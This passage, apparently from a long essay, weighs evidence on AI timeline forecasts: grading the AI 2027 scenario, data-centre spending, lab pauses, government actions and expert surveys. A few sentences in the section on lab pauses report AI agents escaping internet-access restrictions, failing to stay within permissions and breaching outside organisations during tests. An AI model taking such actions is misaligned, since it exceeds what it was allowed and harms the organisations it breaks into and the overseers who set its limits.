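Dividing the forecast's remaining time by 0.65 moves the start of the rapid phase from the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, to the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. The end of the phase moves from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in computing power and staff, and with that adjustment they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

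The figure of 65% hides large differences between measures:

- **Coding tests.** The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was meant to reach 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The test itself may account for some of the gap. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found faulty marking in at least 59.4% of the 138 difficult problems it examined.
- **Length of coding tasks.** Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the path they first published, which contained a plotting error.
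- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Speed of AI research.** This was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025.

The overall figure also depends on how you average. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The paper prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it treats as less important than what AI systems can do.

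In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, and that company valuations now looked about on track. The scenario has the leading company's annual revenue reaching $55 billion by the end of 2026. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who said Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

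The people who wrote the scenario gave these grades themselves, and some may be generous. They rated most of the qualitative predictions as on pace, although the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months and they now put the real lead at two months or less. One reader pointed out that they didn't say which company was ahead. Another, commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

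AI progress will also become harder to measure. The model projects that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete with 80% reliability coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. METR, whose measurements the model uses, said in May 2026 that its figures were unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours.

A scenario's dates can also differ from its writers' best guesses. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace counts against the scenario but is roughly what Kokotajlo now expects.

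Early milestones support a forecast only if people who reject it expected something different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Since forecasters as a group predicted scores that were too high, the results should lower confidence in early dates for human-level AI a little. But the same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies actually earned. Someone who expected AI to become a large, ordinary industry could also have predicted all these figures correctly.

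One good record doesn't make a forecaster reliable, either. Many people take *AI 2027* seriously because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, says he got nearly all of it right. Some of the errors it lists were dates he put too late. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. The record is impressive, but we know about it because it was good, and nobody has graded all the AI forecasts that bloggers wrote in 2021.

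More ordinary short-range forecasts have had mixed results. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several bold ones that failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, although in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which one of the problems concerns. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, written by investors, marks 33 of its own 69 forecasts as correct. In 2024 it marked as wrong a 2023 forecast that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, though this did happen later.

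### Did the ignored forecasts that came true have anything in common?

The table compares the seven historical cases on two features that seem likely to matter. The first is whether the forecast would come true if a measurable trend continued. The second is whether it depended on something nobody yet knew how to make.

| Forecast | Trend only had to continue | Needed an unknown invention | Came true on time |
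|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1933 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A general European war, before 1914 | No | No | Yes |
| A pandemic, January 2020 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rapid growth of solar power, 2009 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machines that do all human work, 1965 | No | Yes | No |
| Electricity too cheap to meter, 1954 | No | No | No |
| Molecular assemblers, 1995 | No | Yes | No |

Both forecasts with a trend behind them came true, but so did two without one. Two of the three that failed needed an unknown invention, but so did the forecast of nuclear energy, which came true. Each feature therefore sorts five of the seven cases correctly. Tossing a coin for each case would produce a pattern at least this clear, in either direction, about 45% of the time. Even a perfect sort would be weak evidence if somebody had found the feature by searching. A feature assigned by coin toss has a 1 in 64 chance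 of sorting all seven correctly, but among twenty such features, the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

Inaction can be a poor guide even when the people concerned have studied the forecast. The American commission on automation had studied its question and was right. But Rutherford was wrong despite knowing more about the nucleus than almost anybody, and so was the International Energy Agency, which published hundreds of pages on energy every year. People who examine a forecast can evidently still assume that known methods are the only ones, or that growth is about to slow.

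The two larger studies independently support relying on trends, which makes the case stronger than the seven examples alone suggest. In Mullins's study, extending numerical trends had the highest success rate of any method used for more than a few forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best in the field with the clearest trends. Neither study separately examined forecasts that informed people had ignored, so trends may matter more or less for those.

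This evidence supports some parts of the AI forecast more than others. A prediction that AI systems will manage longer coding tasks next year extends a measured trend, as the solar forecast did. The world economy's growth rate has been roughly flat for a century, so a forecast of 30% a year extends no such trend. It also requires both the technology to arrive and the economy to respond as predicted. Strauss, for example, was right that reactors would work but wrong about the price of electricity. Mullins found that only 18% of economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of technology forecasts.

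## What companies, insiders and governments have done about AI forecasts

By late 2026, technology companies, AI researchers and governments had all responded to AI in some way, but people with very different beliefs can take the same action. A family on a flood plain might buy tinned food whether or not it expects a flood, but if it carries its furniture upstairs, it probably expects one.

You can judge what an action shows about an actor's beliefs by asking how much more likely it would be if the actor expected transformative AI than if they expected an ordinary profitable technology. This likelihood ratio measures evidence about what the actor believes, not about whether the belief is true. If you think there is a 20% chance that a company's directors expect transformative AI, an action that is twice as likely if they do raises your estimate to 33%, and one that is ten times as likely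 raises it to 71%. The ratio is usually low when the action would also make money in an ordinary AI boom, and higher when the actor gives up something valuable.

### Spending on data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Alphabet and Amazon have raised their plans since then. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists their plans from early in the year as $175–185 billion for Alphabet and about $200 billion for Amazon. By July, Alphabet planned to spend $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and Amazon about $220 billion, according to *Fortune*.

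In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count such investment as useful evidence because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". It is less clear what the companies are betting on. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) tried to work this out from the spending of the same four companies and Oracle.

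| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by the five companies | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, American investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies wouldn't spend this much unless they expected at least to break even. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to productivity, so if AI companies become twice as productive, they want twice as much equipment. The calculation has four steps:

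1. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned $620 billion of it.
2. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor of x. The companies expand their equipment to $620 billion times x, and replace a quarter of this larger stock in each of the next three years.
3. Adding the old equipment that wears out in the first year, they spend $620 billion × (1.75x − 0.75) over four years.
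4. Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so x is about 2.7.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of American output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. That is far less than an industrial revolution, but a lot for one technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at which tasks AI could do, estimated in 2024 that it would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years.

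Wachter and Wachter also report much higher figures, which don't come from the spending. They add a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same again in 2030. They chose 50% because forecasts of AI vary so widely and even odds represent the greatest uncertainty.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Total addition to GDP | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
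| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

They call the last case a singularity, though it falls far short of the 30% annual growth that Davidson calls explosive.

An estimate based on share prices puts the chance of another jump at 4% a year after 2030, which gives expected long-run growth of about 7%. This assumes that dividends across the whole S&P 500 grow as fast as the AI sector does. Share buybacks also raise the dividend on each remaining share without any growth in the economy, so 7% may be too high. In one version of the model, precautionary saving keeps the rise in the safe interest rate to half a percentage point even after AI dominates the economy, so heavy investment is compatible with little change in bond yields.

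Even the factor of 2.7 is uncertain, because three quarters of the $2,452 billion was forecast spending and no company had published a plan for 2027. If spending in 2027 matches the 2026 forecast, the factor falls to about 2.4.

The companies may also be competing for the same customers. If five equal companies each expected to drive out the other four, each would build enough for the whole market. Together they would own five times as much equipment as before, even if none of them expected AI to become more productive. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and repeat the calculation for each company separately, which gives factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that every company expects to need much more equipment, but not that all their expectations could come true together.

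They also accept that the boom could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that if the optimism behind high share prices lasts long enough, the investment it funds can leave the economy with so much equipment that high investment makes sense even without the optimism. On this account, companies may be building because investors are willing to pay for it, and not because their directors have studied AI timelines.

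By a rough calculation, AI companies' investment in equipment could pay off if AI became a very large industry in an otherwise normal economy. Wachter and Wachter assume that the equipment must earn a 15% return and also cover the 25% that wears out each year, so every $100 of it has to bring in $40 a year. The $1.7 trillion of equipment in their model would have to earn about $670 billion a year. That is about 2% of American GDP, and the companies sell all over the world.

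A company that expected transformative AI would almost certainly be building data centres, but so might one that expected only excellent sales. A likelihood ratio of about two therefore seems reasonable for treating construction as evidence that a company expects transformative AI. Plans for 2028 may be more informative. If construction took no time, companies in the model that expected no further jump would spend only about $420 billion that year, to replace worn-out equipment, while those that saw a 50% chance of another jump would spend about $1.7 trillion.

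### Companies that buy AI

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds little connection between large companies' use of AI and their capital spending, since most of them rent AI over the internet and don't build data centres. They can cancel if the results disappoint, so renting is a weak sign that they believe AI forecasts.

Some evidence suggests that companies beyond the giants are investing too. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures each company's AI beta, which is how strongly its share price responds to AI. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure in September 2025 spent about 9.6% more on buildings and equipment over the following three quarters, after allowing for their spending a year earlier. You would expect an increase of that size from managers who see a good market.

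Companies outside AI have been cautious about investing. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, cites an analyst who found that American companies' equipment investment would have shrunk without AI and called the decline "worryingly broad-based". This caution is weak evidence of what companies believe about AI. Furniture makers who expected their customers to be several times richer in ten years might add factories, or they might wait because AI could soon make today's factories obsolete.

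More companies are using AI, though the results so far are modest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months of Census Bureau surveys. McKinsey found the same month that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

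In software, gains from AI can shrink before they reach customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Even when programmers write code much faster, other people still have to test and approve it, and customers still have to want the software.

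### What the laboratories say and what they give up

AI laboratories make the boldest forecasts and benefit when others believe them. OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company trying to raise that much has reason to sound confident whatever its managers privately think. Warnings of danger can help too, since they imply the product is powerful.

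Holding back products costs money, so it is better evidence. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28. It paused training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

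These decisions, however, followed specific failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. Failures like these could lead managers to pause even if they didn't expect AI to transform civilisation. The pauses show that managers think their current systems can do serious damage, and perhaps that they expect later ones to be worse. A ratio of two or three seems fair. It would be higher if a laboratory gave up a profitable, trouble-free model solely because of what its successors might do.

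In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Semafor* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that cared only about sales might do this, but so might one that expected transformative AI and didn't trust its rivals to build it safely. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, so the decision is weak evidence of whether Anthropic expects transformative AI.

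In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with evaluators. Letting evaluators in has real drawbacks for a company, but a coordinated slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead.

The most persuasive actions are by individuals who lose money as a result. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September before his shares in the company had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. People who sign an open letter, such as *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, usually give up much less.

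Suppose 2% of laboratory staff who expect catastrophe would resign like this, compared with 0.2% of other staff. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the person expecting catastrophe. Staying has a ratio of 0.98, so, like refusing one of Caplan's bets, it is very weak evidence against that belief. Staff who expect catastrophe may stay to make the technology safer from inside, or because they like the pay.

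### A fund built on short timelines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay series that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. He then started an investment fund, Situational Awareness, named after the essays. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, mostly in companies that supply AI with chips, power and data centres. It also planned smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind.

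Aschenbrenner's fund is a clear case of somebody acting on a forecast, but we know why he acted mainly because he wrote down his reasons. An investor who had never heard of AI timelines could have invested in the same chip and power companies because their orders were growing. Aschenbrenner also earns fees from managing other people's money, so his essays help his business.

Public filings can't settle whether investors have acted on AI forecasts. Large American investment managers have to report their holdings of listed shares and certain options every quarter, but not government bonds or shares they have borrowed and sold. A fund could therefore bet against long-dated bonds, as Chow and colleagues recommend, without the bet appearing in its filings.

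### What governments have done

Governments have started to use the language of transformative AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A few days later, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Gizmodo*. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. The US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

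The accord commits its signatories to little. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. A president might sign such a document because he expected transformative AI, or because he wanted to reassure voters after a summer of hacking stories.

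The European Union has gone further by making its rules binding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include people losing control of an AI system, according to the accompanying code of practice. Officials would have little reason to write that rule if they saw AI as an ordinary office tool. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is weak evidence of what officials expect, because rules about hiring would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

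Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, with an initial £100 million. The institute tests whether models can help people build weapons, so officials evidently think AI might do more than improve customer service. But £100 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of a year's public spending, so even a small chance of disaster would justify it. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law a week later.

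China's recent AI measures are easier to explain without assuming that its government expects transformative AI. Rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 aims to spread AI through industry and daily life, as a government might once have done with electricity.

Government budgets look much as they did before. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, expected the economy to grow by just under 2% a year for most of the next decade. Because the office aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, it could have published the same figure even if it saw a 10% chance of explosive growth. A published plan for what the government would do if growth reached 10%, or if millions of people lost their jobs within a year, would be a better sign that it believed the forecasts.

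In a report drafted mainly by language models under researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues offer another reason governments have been slow to act. Officials have long made little use of forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows how their decisions would change the outcome. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030 still doesn't know whether a new law would change that chance to 10% or 30%.

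One proposal is that governments treat AI as defence planners treat an attack on Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Governments would write plans now and reconsider them when agreed warning signs appear, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic says its models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That figure doesn't measure the same thing as the second warning sign, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but a government following this advice would want to check it soon.

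Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before adjusting policy for workers, so a labour ministry that has done little may be following a sensible plan. Governments may also keep their contingency plans secret, in which case outsiders could mistake a well-prepared defence ministry for one that had never thought about AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for transformation in the economy. They are based on a simple model in which companies use workers and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment).

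The most important number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. If it is above one, a 10% fall in the price of machines leads companies to use over 10% more of them per worker, so machines take a growing share of spending. Since the economy can produce more machines but not more workers, growth then speeds up. If the elasticity is below one, the shortage of workers increasingly holds growth back.

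In one of Nordhaus's examples, the workforce is constant, machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. He circulated the work for several years before publication, and the early versions used data up to about 2015. The table compares his results with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which the lab updated in July 2026.

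| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Unclear; it was close to one | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but about a century too slow | Still rising; "strong evidence" |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out because theory doesn't settle the direction |
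| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Rising; "mild" or "strong", depending on the measure |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | No | Not yet tracked |

Nordhaus put dates on the two positive results by extending their trends. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and in his model economic growth would then pass 20% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

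The Stanford researchers now follow twelve indicators, including energy use and real interest rates. They rate six as neutral, four as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong evidence, and they see "no decisive evidence" overall. Output and productivity, which matter most, are among the six neutral indicators.

Even the two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and ask whether today's figures are unusually high compared with the trend's level in 2010, so a series that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before ChatGPT.

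An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is in the top 20% of the simulated range, and as strong evidence if it is in the top 5%. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators would usually receive one of these ratings by chance. Six actually did, but many of the indicators move together.

Nordhaus's tests are much better at detecting a transformation under way than at predicting one. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter objected that the paper relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. The commenter still took the results as evidence against an early singularity and, on economic grounds alone, put the chance of one by 2100 at probably below 50%.

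If AI systems become able to do all human work in 2031, productivity figures for 2026 might still look almost the same as they would if that never happened, because systems that don't exist yet can't produce anything. Flat productivity is therefore strong evidence that the transformation hasn't begun, but weak evidence about the next five years. It is stronger evidence against forecasts in which growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over one task after another.

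### Whom the charge of inaction still fits

The table ranks the main actions by how strongly they suggest that the actor expects transformative AI. The ratios are rough judgements, and someone who knew the people involved could reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | Ratio | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning over catastrophe and losing shares | About 10 | Personal conflict, or a better offer |
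| Pausing training or withholding a model | 2 to 3 | Current systems are unsafe or could lead to lawsuits |
| Spending hundreds of billions on data centres | About 2 | Strong sales, cheap finance, fear of losing customers |
| Running a fund that buys AI suppliers | About 2 | An ordinary boom, and fees |
| Binding rules on loss of control | About 2 | Cheap insurance against an unlikely disaster |
| Voluntary accords and bold public claims | 1 to 1.5 | Publicity and fundraising |
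| Using AI tools at work | About 1 | They save money |

You can't multiply the ratios in the column together. The resignation and the spending are evidence about different people, and several of the pauses followed the same few incidents, so they aren't independent.

The laboratories have now given up revenue and time because of what their systems might do, and some of their staff have given up more. The large technology companies have acted on a forecast that AI will be enormously profitable, but their spending doesn't show that they expect more than that. Most other companies treat AI as a useful tool. Governments have created institutes, passed laws and introduced new terms, but they still budget for an ordinary future. Bond investors are harder to classify. Andrews and Farboodi found signs that they pay attention to new models, but yields remain within their normal range.

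The people closest to the technology have done the most to act on forecasts about it. They may have seen evidence that others haven't, which would make the inaction of outsiders less informative. But people who already expect transformative AI are more likely to apply for jobs at AI laboratories, so the laboratories would be full of believers even if their staff knew only what a careful reader could learn from published research.

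## What disagreement among experts shows

If experts are willing to answer questions, we can ask them what they believe instead of inferring it from their actions. Several groups now ask experts when they expect AI of a stated ability and how they expect it to affect the economy. The predicted dates differ by decades, partly because the experts disagree and partly because the groups ask different questions.

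### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, as well as superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results for April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to be on sale to the public and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker.

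The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date is easy to misread without that condition. Multiplying by 80% gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This treats the medians as if one person had given all of them.)

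Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the earlier surveys, that date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

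Other groups give earlier dates. On Metaculus in late July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The heads of the leading laboratories have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a summary of the Institute's early results.

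| Who answered | What they dated | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus members | AI that passes tests of conversation, knowledge and robot control | 2032 |
| 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters (the Institute) | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
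| Experts (the Institute) | The same | 2050 |
| Researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |

Some forecasters who study AI timelines full time expect faster progress than any of these groups. The AI Futures Project slightly shortened its timelines in its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

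Experts on the same panel also disagree with one another. In the Institute's 2025 surveys, the top quarter of experts put the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, while the bottom quarter put it at 30%. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so knowing which expert to believe would still leave about half of the variation.

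### Different questions under the same name

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list five expected arrival dates for transformative AI, from 2027 to 2047, and see a growing consensus that it is approaching fast. But the forecasts define transformative AI differently. The 2047 date, from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, is for machines that can do every task, whatever happens to economic growth, while Ajeya Cotra's 2040 date is for AI that would transform the economy.

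The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be better and cheaper at every task by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. In the 2023 survey, the answers to the same two questions were 69 years apart. The gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour also requires companies to deploy the technology, but the survey asked when automation would become possible, not when employers would adopt it. AI Impacts' researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think wording and definitions account for part of it. You could therefore use the same survey to argue that experts expect human-level AI in 16 years or in 72.

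Other choices affect the date too. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 50%, instead of the chance by a particular year, is the sort of change that can move it by 10 to 15 years. Respondents also give only a few points each, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

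Even careful readers can misunderstand a survey question. Wladawsky-Berger reported that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what share of its panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought 23% of her colleagues would call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows. The 2050 date has a similar weakness because it is when experts expect most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. An expert who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date.

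Forecasts of harm also depend on definitions. In an MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much, so we can infer almost nothing from these figures about the risk of extinction.

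### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. About half of those respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Paul Christiano estimated the possible size of this bias in a discussion of the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, a survey result of 40% would mean that only about 20% of all researchers were worried. The same adjustment reduces the latest figure from 51% to about 26%, so about a quarter of the field would still see a substantial risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argued that the 2023 survey may have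 had an alarmist bias. For timelines, the bias might be in the opposite direction, because AI companies publish less than they used to and their researchers are probably underrepresented.

Self-selected audiences can be even less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median estimate of the same risk was in the 40–60% range before the event, compared with 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The organisers asked a slightly different question more than two years after the survey, but they think self-selection probably explains part of the difference.

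Financial interests may influence answers too. The head of an AI company can raise more money by predicting fast progress, while a professor who has spent twenty years on a different approach may hope the current one fails. But if interests explained most of the disagreement, people in the same job would largely agree. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A recent survey of economic forecasts found the same pattern.

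### Economists who expect powerful AI and ordinary growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect the American economy. Basil Halperin, a co-author, also helped to develop the argument from interest rates. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

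The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. Forecasts differed more within groups than between them. On average, the economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so they weren't dismissing AI.

The survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI can do years of research in months or days and outperform every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still expected growth of only about 3.5% a year, compared with the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

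The new survey fills much of the gap that Davidson found in an earlier survey of growth experts, which did not cover advanced AI. The economists in the new survey did consider it, and most rejected explosive growth, citing the historical record, slow adoption, ageing populations and possible bottlenecks. However, their forecasts varied much more in the rapid scenario than in general, so the median makes them look more united than they are.

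If bond investors think like these economists, ordinary yields aren't surprising. In the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 3.5% adds 1.5 percentage points to the real interest rate if everybody is certain that progress will be rapid. If they see a one in five chance of it, the rise is about 0.3 points, which other influences on yields would easily hide.

Karger and colleagues found that the economists' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what powerful AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. For example, suppose two economists expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. If one sees a 10% chance of rapid progress and the other a 30% chance, their average forecasts are 2.15% and 2.45%. Now suppose they agree on a 20% chance, but one expects growth of 2.5% after rapid progress and the other expects 10%. Their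 average forecasts are then 2.1% and 3.6%, a gap five times as large.

Published estimates differ even more widely. Acemoglu's low estimate amounts to about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu see about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human workers. They and Acemoglu disagree about whether AI could do enough of both production and research to restart the feedback loop that Davidson described, and a faster chatbot can't settle that disagreement.

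### Two attempts to resolve the disagreement

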